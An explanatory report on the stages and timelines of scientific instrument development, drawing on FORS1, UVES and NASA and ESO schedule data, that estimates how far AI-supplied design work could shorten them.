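# How long new scientific instruments take to design, build, calibrate and adopt, and how much of that time AI could save

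## The stages of instrument development and the question AI raises

A scientific instrument is a device for measuring what people cannot sense, or cannot sense precisely enough. For example, a telescope gathers light too faint for the eye, and a seismometer records ground motion too slight to feel. Instrument development is the work of turning the need for a measurement into a device that scientists use routinely. It starts with defining what the measurement has to achieve, continues through design, construction and testing, and ends when people who did not build the device get reliable results from it. This can take a long time. The consortium behind MOSAIC, a spectrograph for the Extremely Large Telescope that the European Southern Observatory (ESO) is building in Chile, held its kick-off meeting in March 2023 and plans for the instrument to be accepted at the telescope in early 2034.

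Design fills only part of those years. A much smaller instrument, an invented one, is enough to show what fills the rest.

### One instrument from requirement to users

A spectrometer splits light by wavelength and records its brightness at each one. *Redefining the scientific method* counts spectrometers among the instruments that each helped make at least a tenth of all major discoveries. Suppose a combustion laboratory wants to measure the temperature inside a small flame without inserting a probe. Part of the flame's blue-green light comes from a molecule of two carbon atoms. That light consists of many narrow lines, some only about 0.1 nanometers apart, whose relative brightness depends on temperature. No spectrometer in the building can both separate the lines and measure them fast enough to follow the flame's flicker, so the laboratory decides to build one that can.

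A scientific requirement might be to measure a temperature to within 50 degrees, a hundred times a second. Someone has to translate that into specifications for the designer, such as that the instrument must separate wavelengths 0.1 nanometers apart, cover the range from 480 to 540 nanometers, and record a spectrum every ten milliseconds. Fabricant (2026), in *What I Wish I had Known When I Began Building Astronomical Instruments*, treats this translation as the core of the concept stage and warns that tracking requirements later cannot make up for a concern that the first analysis missed.

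The concept is a working principle with rough numbers attached. Here a narrow slit admits the light, and a mirror sends it as a parallel beam onto a diffraction grating, a surface whose fine grooves throw each wavelength off at its own angle. A second mirror focuses the result on a camera. Two wavelengths that differ by Δλ land on the camera at a distance of roughly

Δx ≈ f × Δλ / d

from each other, where f is the focal length of the second mirror and d the spacing of the grooves. With a focal length of 300 millimeters and 1,200 grooves per millimeter, lines 0.1 nanometers apart land 0.036 millimeters apart. That is nearly three pixels on a camera with pixels 0.013 millimeters wide, which will do if nothing blurs the image.

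Simulation tests whether a spectrograph design would work. Ray-tracing software follows thousands of light rays through a model of the mirrors and the grating, and shows that the spectral lines stay sharp in the middle of the camera but smear toward the edges, so the designer picks a different mirror. A second program computes how the metal base bends and expands. It predicts that a warm afternoon would shift the whole spectrum by a pixel or two, so the base plate must be made of an alloy that barely expands.

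Detailed design then settles everything a workshop or supplier must know: drawings with a tolerance on every dimension, wiring, parts lists and control software. Designers can easily forget something. Fabricant recalls looking at a newly assembled instrument and realizing it had no access hatches, so reaching the inside would mean undoing the whole assembly.

Next the laboratory orders and makes the parts. The mirrors and the camera come from a catalog, an in-house workshop mills the base plate, and a specialist firm makes the grating. A part's *lead time* is the time from order to arrival, including the weeks the order waits in a queue. A fixed price doesn't guarantee the delivery date, and Fabricant advises buyers to question a supplier's schedule before they accept a quote, because they have little recourse if it slips afterwards.

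*Integration* joins the finished parts into a working instrument. In the flame spectrometer, the first spectrum shows a faint second copy of every line. The builders cover one surface after another with black card and, after some days, trace the copy to a reflection from the camera window. They make and fit a small metal screen, then test again. Each round of diagnosing a fault, changing the hardware and retesting is an *iteration*, and nobody knows in advance how many an instrument will need.

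*Commissioning* is the first testing and adjustment of the complete instrument in the place where people will use it. The burner room's ventilation fan shakes the mirrors, a problem that didn't occur on the bench upstairs. *Calibration* establishes how the instrument's readings relate to known standards, and with what error. Lamps that emit at accurately known wavelengths, such as cadmium at 508.6 nanometers, show which wavelength each pixel records. A lamp of known brightness shows how the camera's sensitivity varies with color, which matters here because the temperature is calculated from ratios of brightness.

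Then a visiting group tries the spectrometer on its own burner, follows the manual, and gets temperatures 200 degrees too high, because the manual leaves out a step that the builders perform without thinking. *Adoption*, the spread of an instrument from its builders to users who obtain reliable results without them, begins in earnest once someone adds the missing step. Software can also delay adoption. According to Fabricant, the programs that turn raw readings into usable data are sometimes not ready when an instrument is commissioned, and nobody can judge whether the instrument works until they are.

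### Milestones in formal projects

The builders of a laboratory spectrometer can move from one stage to the next without noticing, but large public projects hold reviews between stages. NASA calls such a review point a *control gate* or milestone, where the people with authority over the project evaluate its progress and decide what happens next.

At the *preliminary design review* (PDR), a NASA project has to show that its design concept meets all the requirements at acceptable risk and within cost and schedule limits. Detailed design follows, and at the *critical design review* (CDR) the project has to show that the design is mature enough for full-scale fabrication, assembly and testing. ESO also holds a PDR, but it calls its counterpart to the CDR the *final design review* (FDR).

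*Delivery* is the handover of a built and tested instrument to its spacecraft, telescope or laboratory. The nearest ESO milestone is *Preliminary Acceptance Europe* (PAE), at which ESO checks the finished instrument against its specifications and authorizes shipment to Chile. *Preliminary Acceptance Chile* (PAC) comes after tests on the sky. The post-launch assessment review, in which NASA judges whether a spacecraft is ready for routine operation, is similar to PAC but not an exact equivalent.

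| What the project must show | NASA | ESO | In the flame spectrometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept meets the requirements | PDR | PDR | Simulated lines stay sharp across the camera |
| The design is detailed enough to build | CDR | FDR | Drawings go to the workshop |
| The instrument works where its builders tested it | Delivery | PAE | It leaves the bench for the burner room |
| The instrument works where people will use it | Post-launch assessment review | PAC | It gives correct temperatures for a test flame |

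The same phase letter can cover different work in different projects, so the lengths of two projects' Phase C, for example, may not be comparable. In NASA's *Exploration Systems Engineering*, Phase C covers final design and fabrication, Phase D covers assembly, test and launch, and Phase E is the operation of the finished system. In the MOSAIC plan, Phase C ends with the final design, Phase D includes manufacturing, and Phase E covers packing, shipping and acceptance in Chile.

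A review can also continue after the meeting ends. HARMONI, another spectrograph for the Extremely Large Telescope, had its preliminary design review (PDR) meeting at the end of 2017. Experts spent a week examining the optics, mechanics, software and electronics, and found technical issues that needed more work. The team dealt with them, and ESO's *ELT’s HARMONI spectrograph passes Preliminary Design Review* (2018) announced the success in December of that year.

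Projects also let stages overlap. The MOSAIC plan has a separate final design review for parts with long lead times in late 2027, well over a year before the review of the whole instrument in 2029, so those parts can be ordered before the full design is finished. The W. M. Keck Observatory in Hawaii goes further. Under the *WMKO Instrument Development Guide Vol. II* (Kassis, 2024), most Keck projects have no separate detailed design phase, and each subsystem can move into fabrication while others are still being designed. Keck works this way because a small team cannot afford to keep paying people who have finished their own part and are waiting for the slowest subsystem. For its largest projects, Keck can still hold a full detailed design review before major purchases.

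### Calendar time, effort and the critical path

*Calendar time* is the time between two dates, whether or not anyone was working. *Effort* is the amount of work done, which projects measure in person-years (or FTE-years, for "full-time equivalent"). If a laboratory orders a grating and it arrives sixteen weeks later, the purchase takes sixteen weeks of calendar time and perhaps an hour of effort.

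For some work, people and time are interchangeable. The GAO, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, gives the basic rule in its guide to assessing schedules that a task's duration equals the work it requires divided by the number of people available, or D = W / n. A job of two person-days takes one person two days, two people one day, and one half-time person four days.

But the rule has limits, which matter more for instruments than for most office work. On complex tasks, extra people may lengthen the job because they have to coordinate. Other tasks have a fixed duration. A satellite, for example, needs the same number of days in a vacuum test chamber however many engineers work on it. Some periods involve only waiting. Builders have to let a concrete basement wall cure before they can strip the forms, and the spectrometer's builders have to let the glue set under a mirror.

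Effort is also harder to find in the records than duration. Colless, Cirasuolo and colleagues (2024) reviewed six recent projects at ESO's Paranal Observatory in Chile and could compare planned with actual dates, but had no figures for the person-years that partner institutes had put in. They considered the time from kick-off to PAE the fairest measure of a project's duration. Keck instead counts from the start of preliminary design, which may come after two and a half to three and a half years of concept and proposal work for a brand-new instrument.

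Even a task that does get faster may not bring the finish any closer. Take four tasks from the flame spectrometer:

| Task | Can start after | Weeks | Slack in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical design | (start) | 4 | 0 |
| Supplier makes the grating | Optical design | 16 | 0 |
| Control software | Optical design | 10 | 6 |
| Assembly and alignment | Grating and software | 3 | 0 |

The grating and the software proceed side by side, and assembly needs both, so the total is

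4 + max(16, 10) + 3 = 23 weeks.

Halving the software task, from ten weeks to five, leaves the total at 23 weeks, because assembly still has to wait for the grating. The sequence of optical design, grating and assembly is the *critical path*, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices* define as the path of longest duration through the schedule. It determines the earliest date the project can finish. The software is not on that path and has six weeks of *slack* (NASA's word is "float"), so it could run six weeks late without delaying anything.

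Halving the optical design time, by contrast, saves the full two weeks. Halving the wait for the grating saves six weeks rather than eight, because the project would then be waiting for the software. If both desk tasks, the optical design and the software, took no time, fourteen weeks of work would disappear, but the spectrometer would be ready only four weeks sooner.

Real schedules have many more branches, and where branches meet, the next step can't start until the last of them is finished. The GAO warns that risks multiply at these points. If assembly needed ten parts, each with an independent 90 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance of all ten arriving on time would be about 35 percent.

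### The question

If AI could supply as much competent design work as a project could use, at any hour and at little cost, which stages of instrument development would get shorter, and by how much?

The question arises because some writers expect AI to compress a century of progress into a decade or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make that forecast for technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and Amodei makes a similar one for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He credits much of past progress in biology to a few discoveries, many of them new tools for measurement. Much of science has to wait for such tools. Of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries that Krauss (2026) examined in *Discovery tools*, 149 were new methods or instruments.

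Design labor here means work that somebody can do at a computer, such as choosing a concept, simulating it, drawing the parts and writing the software. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) similarly supposes, for all of science, that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every task that needs only a computer, and asks what would then limit progress.

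A wider version of the question adds work on the hardware itself, such as tracking down the reflection in the flame spectrometer, tuning its alignment and running it for visitors. AI would have to do this work through sensors and motors or by instructing people. In both versions, the quantity to estimate is the calendar time saved between the first requirement and reliable use by outsiders. An estimate that stopped at delivery would leave out adoption, and all eight senior biomedical researchers consulted for *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) named the uptake of new tools as a critical bottleneck.

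## How to divide one instrument's timeline into stages

Dividing a timeline means finding the date of each milestone, subtracting each date from the next, and giving every interval the name of a stage. The subtraction is easy. The result depends on choices that people often make without noticing, so it is better to make them openly and in order:

1. Choose the event that starts the clock and the event that stops it.
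2. Date the milestones in between, using documents by the people who built or bought the instrument.
3. Where two stages ran side by side, decide which of them gets the months.
4. Mark the periods in which the instrument was waiting for something.
5. Trace the critical path backward from the finish.

FORS1, a combined camera and spectrograph, makes a good example because its builders and ESO published enough dates to check against one another. Three German astronomical institutes built it, along with a near-identical twin, for ESO's Very Large Telescope (VLT), a group of four 8.2-meter telescopes on Cerro Paranal in Chile. Boffin, Derie and colleagues (2020), in *FORS-Up*, date the contract to December 1991, the PDR to April 1992, the FDR to September 1994, PAE to July 1998, and first light, the instrument's first exposure of the sky, to September 1998. The intervals are

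4 + 29 + 46 + 2 = 81 months.

If design means everything from the contract to the FDR, it took 33 months, or 41 percent of the total. When dates are precise only to the month, an interval can be off by almost a month either way. That error hardly matters for the 46 months before PAE, but it could be almost half of the two-month interval after it.

### Start and end

People had been thinking about FORS for years before the contract was signed, though the contract date is a convenient place to start the timeline. A working group of astronomers recommended a set of instruments of this type for the VLT in July 1986. Bernard Delabre later drew up a conceptual design for ESO, and the German institutes refined it for their bid. They passed a preliminary design review only four months after signing, probably because much of the preliminary design already existed.

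The people involved didn't agree on a starting point either. ESO's *First Major Astronomical Instrument Mounted on VLT* (1998) gives "seven years of design and construction". In *Successful Commissioning of FORS1*, the builders, Appenzeller, Fricke and colleagues (1998), describe watching the work of the past nine years hang from a crane. Twelve years passed between the working group's report and first light.

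The choice of end date is just as open. *Commissioning of the FORS instruments at the ESO VLT*, by Seifert, Appenzeller and colleagues, describes two commissioning periods after first light, with a pause between them to study the data and correct problems. Regular observing began on April 1, 1999. That date is a better end than first light for estimating how long outsiders have to wait for an instrument.

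| Clock runs | Total months | Before contract | Contract to FDR | FDR to PAE | After PAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract to first light | 81 | not counted | 33 (41%) | 46 (57%) | 2 (2%) |
| Contract to regular operations | 88 | not counted | 33 (38%) | 46 (52%) | 9 (10%) |
| July 1986 report to first light | 146 | 65 (45%) | 33 (23%) | 46 (32%) | 2 (1%) |
| July 1986 report to regular operations | 153 | 65 (42%) | 33 (22%) | 46 (30%) | 9 (6%) |

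The same 33 months of design make up 41 percent of one timeline and 22 percent of another. If the 65 months before the contract also count as design, the share in the bottom row rises to 64 percent. I would not trust that figure much, because those months also include ESO's approval of the whole VLT in December 1987, its choice of instruments in February 1990 and a competitive call for bids. The working groups had started in 1985, so the timeline could begin up to 18 months earlier.

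A stage's share of the timeline therefore means little without the timeline's start and end dates, and two instruments' shares are comparable only if both timelines start and end at the same events.

### Dating the milestones

Even after the start and end of each stage are defined, sources can give conflicting dates. Appenzeller and colleagues, writing in the year FORS1 reached the telescope, put its final design review in February 1994, while the 2020 paper says the review "concluded" that September. Both may be right, since the reviewers may have met in February and signed off the last open points in September. HARMONI's preliminary review also took about a year to close after the meeting.

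With the February date, design takes 26 of the 81 months, or 32 percent instead of 41. I lean toward February as the boundary between design and building, because the builders say they began turning the design into hardware immediately after the review.

Planned dates can change, so anyone who compares planned with actual durations has to note which version of the plan they used. ESO's *A Forceful Demonstration by FORS* (1998) describes first light as on time and within budget, but when ESO announced the instrument contracts, it expected to install FORS on the first telescope in 1996. "On time" must therefore refer to a later version of the plan.

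### Overlapping work

From February to September 1994, the builders were apparently making hardware while the design was still under review. Those seven months belong to both stages but can be counted only once in the total. The usual solution is to assign them to whichever stage was holding up the next step. When nobody recorded which stage that was, it is more honest to give a range, which here is 32 to 41 percent for design and 57 to 65 percent for the work between design and PAE.

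Work on two instruments can also overlap. During the final design phase, ESO added a unit for exchanging slit masks to the specification of FORS1's twin, FORS2. The same institutes were designing both instruments, so FORS1's 29 months may include time spent on this unit, which FORS1 never had.

### Marking the waiting

The 46 months between the FDR and PAE look like one long building stage. Appenzeller and colleagues give enough detail to break them up:

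| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 1994 to November 1996 | 26 | The institutes made and assembled the parts |
| November 1996 to January 1998 | 14 | They tested the integrated instrument on a telescope simulator near Munich |
| January to July 1998 | 6 | ESO delivered the final detector; the last tests, packing and shipping followed |

Building in the everyday sense took at most 26 of the 46 months, and testing took most of the rest. Some of that testing may not have been necessary. The first VLT telescope, on which ESO was going to mount FORS1, did not see its own first light until May 1998, according to ESO's *Very Large Telescope VLT*. An instrument ready in early 1997 would have had to wait more than a year for a working telescope.

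Some of the testing was real work. The simulator tilted and rotated the 2.3-ton instrument as a telescope would, and the builders checked whether the image moved, whether the motors and software met ESO's specifications, and what they could still improve. But they had more than a year to do this before the final detector came, and with the telescope late, they had little reason to hurry. Staff records would show how many people were working on FORS1 in 1997. ESO's advance estimate of about 170 person-years doesn't, because it is a single total for designing, building and testing all the instruments in the contracts ESO announced together, of which FORS was only one. I would label the 14 months "testing, with an unknown amount of waiting" and do any later calculation with both zero and 14 months of waiting.

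The two months after PAE show that even a short stage can contain unexplained gaps. FORS1 left Germany by plane on July 4 and reached Paranal on July 10. ESO's *FORS1 at Paranal at the end of the integration phase* records that the team had reassembled and checked it by August 7. The crew did not take it up to the telescope until September 10. That leaves 34 of the 73 days between shipping and first light without a clear explanation, though more tests may have filled some of them.

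The end of the timeline may also include waiting. April 1, 1999 was the first day of one of ESO's half-year observing periods, so visiting astronomers would probably still have started in April even if the instrument had been ready in February.

### Tracing the critical path

You can find the critical path of a finished project by working backward from the end and identifying what held up each step. FORS1's first light needed a working telescope and an instrument on the mountain. The instrument shipped in July because its last tests ended in June. Those tests began in January, when ESO's detector team delivered the final detector with one of the first copies of a new electronic controller. The rest of FORS1 had been assembled since November 1996. The critical path therefore seems to run through the detector, with the telescope nearly critical too, and the German institutes' own hardware probably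 had slack for much of 1997.

I say "seems" because a late delivery doesn't prove that a part was the bottleneck. A detector team that knows the telescope is behind schedule can sensibly work on something else first.

The telescope sets a firm limit on the time saved, though. If AI had halved the 33 months of design and every later stage had taken just as long, FORS1 would have been ready to ship 16 months sooner, in early 1997. It would then have waited for a detector until January 1998 and for a telescope until May. First light could have moved from September to May at best, saving only four of those 16 months. AI could have saved more by also speeding up the telescope and the detector, but estimating how much would require dividing their timelines into stages too.

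### A second case: UVES

ESO built the Ultraviolet-Visual Echelle Spectrograph (UVES) itself, for the second of the four telescopes. D'Odorico (2020), in *The Ultraviolet-Visual Echelle Spectrograph*, dates the kick-off to April 1992 and first light to September 1999, which makes 89 months, eight more than FORS1 took from contract to first light. The steps in between don't match the standard milestones:

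| Milestone | Date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Kick-off, first issue of the specifications | April 1992 | |
| Second issue, with the final requirements | April 1996 | 48 |
| One of the two arms records sunlight at ESO's headquarters | September 1998 | 29 |
| Tests in Europe complete, instrument leaves for Chile | May 1999 | 8 |
| First light | September 1999 | 4 |
| Regular operations | April 2000 | 7 |

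D'Odorico's chronology has no date for a PDR or an FDR, so we can't use it to calculate the share of time spent on design. The specifications of April 1996 show when the requirements settled, 48 months into the 89-month timeline. That 54 percent can't be taken as the design share, because engineers may have gone on drawing long after April 1996 and may have ordered difficult parts before it. UVES needed the largest grating of its kind that anyone had made, as well as large blanks of calcium fluoride for its lenses, and both were among the project's hardest purchases.

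It also shows why they settled late. ESO had planned two copies of UVES, but in 1994 it cancelled the second and gave the remaining one a higher resolution in the red and some new features. It cancelled the second copy partly because the telescopes had been delayed in the VLT schedule of June 1993, which would have tied up staff for longer.

UVES saw first light one month later than the VLT plan of January 1994 had scheduled. SpaceRef's *And Then There Were Three …!* (2000) dates the first light of UVES's telescope to March 1999, while D'Odorico puts it around May. Each of the two instruments therefore reached Chile within a few months of its telescope's first light. This could reflect good planning, or both teams may have worked to the telescope's pace. Either way, their timelines show how long the work took while a telescope was being built, which may be longer than it needed to take. Averages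 over many instruments can have the same problem.

### Common errors and their signs

Projects sometimes count unfinished construction as commissioning. The commissioning group for the Galileo National Telescope, an Italian 3.5-meter telescope on La Palma in the Canary Islands, took it over at the beginning of 1997. The group expected to finish around the end of that year but took about 16 months longer. Bortoletto, Benetti and colleagues (2023), in *The Commissioning Phase*, blame the delay on the lack of a trial assembly for several parts. Nobody had put the second and third mirrors in their frames or tried out the tools for mounting them. The devices that turn the instruments to follow the sky had no cabling, and programmers had to write much of the software on the mountain.

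The group says that a good part of its schedule was really construction and integration. If commissioning means testing a complete telescope, the roughly 17 months before first light in June 1998 count as integration, and at most ten of the 27 months were commissioning. Tasks such as pulling cables, mounting mirrors or writing basic software in a commissioning plan are a sign that it includes construction or integration work.

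Pan-STARRS, a survey project in Hawaii, had a related problem with its first telescope. Burgett (2012), in *PS2*, says a main lesson was that a team should finish as much fabrication and development as it can before it starts commissioning, especially when the same people do both. The team needed about two years to perfect a way of aligning the optics using deliberately unfocused images of stars. Burgett expected the same procedure to take a few weeks on the second telescope. A gap like that between the first and second copies of an instrument is another useful sign, because it shows that most of the two years went into inventing the method rather than carrying it out.

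Orders placed before the design review cause the opposite error, because some manufacturing then happens during the design stage. ESO signed the contract for polishing the VLT's four main mirrors in 1989, before it had chosen Paranal as the site. The glassmaker Schott had started its experiments even earlier; Tarenghi, in *VLT News*, mentions casting tests from before the VLT contract. Starting the fabrication stage at the final design review would count all this work as design, or miss it. To catch this error, one can compare the dates of the large purchase contracts with the date of the review, and give each slow part its own row, from order to delivery.

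A project's official dates can count redesign as part of the build stage. ESO and two Italian observatories are refurbishing FORS1 for another 15 years of use. According to ESO's *The FORS Upgrade Project*, the project started in August 2020, completed its final design in May 2021 and has PAE scheduled for December 2026. Those dates give design nine of 76 months, or 12 percent. But three years after the final design, *Progress on FORS-Up* (Boffin, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) still described the optics for a new calibration unit as "proposed", and the team had yet to buy the new filters. Engineers had also tried out the new motors on FORS1 in February 2020, before the official start. The true design share is surely above 12 percent, but calculating it would require the dates of the drawings.

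A paper from the construction years that uses words like "proposed" and "baseline" suggests that design was still under way, as does a reissued specification. Redesign can also carry over to the next instrument. The team behind the first Pan-STARRS telescope altered its baffles after commissioning had begun, because moonlight was scattering off them, but other improvements had to wait for the second telescope. *Design Differences between the Pan-STARRS PS1 and PS2 Telescopes* (2012) lists a new support for the secondary mirror among them. The first telescope's timeline does not include the time spent on those later improvements.

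People tend to count only the instruments that succeeded, since those have complete records. The second UVES, for example, was a project from April 1992 to April 1994 but never got beyond design. It would be missing from any list of working instruments, as would other projects that ended during design. Leaving them out makes design look like a smaller part of an observatory's work than it is. Researchers can avoid this by sampling from a list drawn up at the start, such as ESO's instrument plan of February 1990, and following every project on it, including the cancelled ones.

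## What the records show about the length of each stage

FORS1 and UVES are only two instruments, and both may have taken as long as they did because their telescopes weren't ready. Larger collections of dates give a better idea of what is normal. The most detailed collection covers space instruments, probably because NASA puts all its projects through similar reviews and keeps the records.

### Eighty-six NASA instruments

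*Instrument Schedule Delays Potential Impact on Mission Development Cost* (Ringler, Chapman and colleagues, 2011) compares planned and actual dates for 86 instruments on 32 NASA missions, including the Spitzer and Chandra space telescopes and the New Horizons probe to Pluto. Most of the team worked for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space projects. They took the dates from NASA's cost records, review presentations and monthly management reports.

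Development time runs from the start of Phase B, when a project begins its preliminary design, until the instrument reaches the spacecraft. The planned durations come from the schedule at the start of Phase B, so a project can't hide a delay by revising its plan later.

| Stage | Planned months | Actual months | Growth in months | Share of actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Phase B to PDR | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 21% |
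| PDR to CDR | 8.8 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 26% |
| CDR to delivery | 15.1 | 22.6 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Total | 32.2 | 42.6 | 10.4 | 100% |

More than half of the actual time and 7.5 of the 10.4 months of delay came after the critical design review (CDR), by which point the design was supposed to be ready to build. The two stages before the CDR together ran 17 percent over plan, and the stage after it ran 50 percent over.

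Better design might have saved some of the time after the CDR. Bitten and Mahr, in *Instrument Schedule Delays*, note that development problems tend to surface late, when they are much harder to work around. Some of the 7.5 months may therefore have gone to fixing design errors that nobody found until the hardware was on a test bench. Ringler's team looked only for trends and correlations and left the causes to a later study.

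The 22.6-month average seems to cover only 44 of the 86 instruments, apparently because the rest had no usable CDR date. The groups in the team's charts of the time from CDR to delivery add up to 44 instruments, and their weighted average is almost exactly 22.6 months. Charts that include 85 or 86 instruments imply a total of 44 to 46 months rather than 42.6. The smaller set has few heavy instruments, which spend a larger share of their time after the CDR, so the 53 percent estimate for that share is probably a little low.

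Mass makes a large difference. The number of instruments behind each pair of figures is in brackets:

| Mass | Phase B to delivery, planned → actual months | CDR to delivery, planned → actual months |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kg | 28 → 35 (19) | 14 → 15 (13) |
| 10–50 kg | 30 → 38 (28) | 14 → 19 (13) |
| 50–100 kg | 40 → 52 (10) | 18 → 28 (4) |
| 100–500 kg | 41 → 57 (20) | 15 → 31 (12) |
| Over 500 kg | 49 → 69 (8) | 27 → 37 (2) |

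Planners allowed 15 months after the CDR for instruments of 100 to 500 kilograms, hardly more than for the lightest ones, and the work took twice that long. The lightest instruments ran seven months late overall but seem to have lost almost no time after the CDR. Either they lost the time during design, or the six missing from the second column were the late ones.

Delays varied a lot even among instruments of similar mass. In the 10 to 50 kilogram group, the average delay and the standard deviation were both about eight months, so finishing on time was not unusual.

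Optical instruments took longest. The five that send out their own light, such as laser altimeters, averaged 58 months against a plan of 41. Passive optical instruments, which include cameras and telescopes, averaged 46 months, X-ray instruments 37, and instruments that measure the masses of atoms or molecules 35. Apart from the passive optical figure, these averages come from small samples, since 48 of the 74 instruments compared were passive optical and no other type had more than nine.

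Ringler and colleagues used these averages to set rules of thumb for spotting optimistic plans. They suggest extra scrutiny for any plan that allows less than 33 months from Phase B to delivery, or less than 15 months after the CDR. Both thresholds match the average planned duration rather than the average actual one, so a 34-month plan would pass even though similar plans ran about ten months late. Their thresholds for particular types of instrument, such as 46 months for passive optical ones, are safer because they use actual durations.

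### Launch windows

The 16 planetary instruments in the NASA study took 36 months on average, and the 50 Earth-orbiting ones took 47. A spacecraft bound for Mars can leave only during a few weeks roughly every 26 months, whereas most Earth satellites can launch at almost any time. If launch deadlines explain the gap, people can do instrument work in about a quarter less time when they have to, even without AI.

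But eight of the eleven months were already in the plans, which allowed 28 months for planetary instruments and 36 for Earth-orbiting ones. Both groups then overran by 30 percent. The deadline may have forced planners to promise shorter schedules, or the planetary instruments may have been smaller, since every kilogram sent to another planet is expensive. Instruments under 50 kilograms averaged 35 to 38 months across all destinations, about the same as planetary instruments. The study doesn't sort instruments by both mass and destination, so it can't separate the two explanations.

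Whole missions give better evidence that deadlines matter. Joumier, Freaner and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of ESA and NASA Acquisition Approaches*, compared 32 NASA missions with 21 from the European Space Agency (ESA), counting from the start of preliminary design to launch:

| Missions | NASA, months | NASA, growth over plan | ESA, months | ESA, growth over plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 53 | 16% | 52 | 9% |
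| Astrophysics | 71 | 38% | 99 | 39% |
| Earth observation | 69 | 40% | 97 | 48% |
| Sun and near-Earth space | 56 | 40% | 80 | 39% |

NASA's six missions to study the Sun and near-Earth space (last row) took only slightly longer than its planetary missions, probably because four of the six were small. A mission can evidently be quick without a launch window, but these six still ran 40 percent over schedule, and missions with a launch window kept much closer to theirs.

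Could planetary missions just be simpler? The comparison includes a complexity index, C, which runs from 0 to 1. Across more than 140 US missions, development time in months followed roughly

T = 23.8 × e^(1.61 C),

although individual missions scattered widely around that curve. The average index for each kind of mission at each agency lay between 0.49 and 0.69. By the formula, a difference that large changes the duration by at most 38 percent. That could cover NASA's gap between planetary and astrophysics missions, which is 33 percent. It can't cover ESA's, which is 88 percent. Cost may explain some of the rest, since two of ESA's five planetary missions were in the cheapest class and none of its astrophysics missions were.

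Planetary instruments overran their schedules by 30 percent, and NASA's planetary missions by 16 percent. The two samples only partly overlap, but the difference makes sense if projects with a fixed launch date recover lost time later, by shortening spacecraft assembly and testing or by spending more. Sixteen months before the Mars 2020 rover launched, SpaceNews reported that problems with two of its instruments were adding to the mission's cost.

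Joumier and colleagues suggest that 53 months may be close to the shortest achievable schedule, an "un-compressible lower limit". But 53 months is an average, so some of the missions behind it must have been quicker. Two of the nine small missions in one of their charts took 37 months from go-ahead to launch. The average shows how long two agencies usually took under a firm deadline, with the staff and suppliers they had. Such a deadline probably limits delays, but the case that it also speeds up work on the instrument itself is weak.

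### Instruments for large telescopes

Ground-based instruments fall even further behind schedule. The six projects in ESO's 2023 review took between 1.3 and 2.5 times as long as planned to reach Preliminary Acceptance Europe (PAE), with a mean of 1.8, compared with about 1.3 for the NASA instruments. Colless and colleagues found that most of the delay in every project came between the final design review and PAE, while the teams were making, assembling and testing hardware.

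The four projects led by outside consortia took an average of 6.7 years (about 80 months) to reach PAE. FORS1 took 79 months from contract to PAE in the 1990s. Engineers may still have made progress, since the newer instruments are more ambitious, but any gain in speed has gone into building harder instruments rather than delivering them earlier.

ESO's own effort also grew, to 1.9 times the plan on average. If the projects had overrun only because people were waiting for parts, effort should have grown much less than calendar time. Either the projects took more work than planned, or staff kept charging hours to them while they were stalled. The review mentions that planners had underestimated how much they would have to coordinate with the observatory or rebuild it around the new instruments, which is one cause of extra work.

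The figures for the United States are estimates from experienced builders rather than records. *Ground-Based Astronomical Instrumentation Development in the United States* (Smee and Hill, 2021) puts the minimum for a new instrument on an 8-meter telescope at six years from the start of conceptual design to commissioning, and says that eight to ten years is not unheard of. Many such instruments take well over a hundred person-years. ESO's 6.7 years cover a shorter span, from the end of the concept phase until before shipping, so the two figures are compatible only if six years really is a minimum.

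The next generation of telescopes will have mirrors around 30 meters across, and nobody has yet finished a major instrument for one. Smee and Hill expect such an instrument to take at least ten years to develop. They expect 20 years for HARMONI and for G-CLEF, a spectrograph for the Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile. HARMONI is estimated to need about 600 person-years of work, which over 20 years is an average of only about 30 people at a time.

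### Instrument first, spacecraft second

A late instrument can delay a whole mission. Of 40 NASA missions in a review that Bitten and Mahr cite, a third had development problems with only their instruments, and another 30 percent had problems with both the instruments and the spacecraft. The mission has to keep paying the spacecraft team while they wait, an expense engineers call the "marching army" cost. On three Earth-observing missions with late instruments, total mission cost grew by about two dollars for every dollar that the instrument's cost grew.

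*Instrument First, Spacecraft Second (IFSS)* (Bitten, Mahr and Freaner, 2011) proposed starting work on the instrument about two years before the spacecraft. By the time spacecraft work began, the instrument would usually have passed its critical design review and most of its problems would be known. The approach suits instruments that can fly on a standard spacecraft, but not those that are built into the spacecraft or determine its design.

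They tested the proposal on models of eleven Earth-observing missions that NASA was considering. For each mission, a simulation randomly drew development times for the spacecraft and each instrument from records of similar hardware, and repeated this 10,000 times. If an instrument was finished after the spacecraft, the simulation added the whole project's monthly costs until the instrument was ready. If it was finished before the spacecraft, the simulation added only the cost of keeping the small instrument team together.

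In Bitten and Mahr's later version of the analysis, the head start saved about $2.5 billion out of nearly $12 billion. It also let NASA launch the full set of missions about a year earlier, and it cut the share of missions that overran their budgets by at least 15 percent from two in three to one in eight.

The year is easy to misread as a faster instrument. In the model of HyspIRI, a proposed satellite for mapping vegetation and surface temperatures, the instruments delayed the project by 12.4 months on average if everyone started together. With an 18-month head start, the average delay fell to 0.3 months. But the spacecraft also started 18 months later. Counted from the first day of work on the instrument, launch therefore came

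18 + 0.3 − 12.4 = 5.9 months

later than before. The missions as a group launched sooner because each one wasted less money, which left more in the annual budget to start the next. No instrument in the simulation took any less time to develop.

The development time of QuikSCAT, a satellite for measuring winds over the ocean, can be misread in the same way. Its builders integrated the instrument with a spacecraft and launched it in about two years, and Bitten and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their proposal. The instrument, SeaWinds, was already largely developed when NASA ordered the spacecraft. The two years therefore cover buying the spacecraft and attaching the instrument to it, but exclude most of the work of designing and building SeaWinds.

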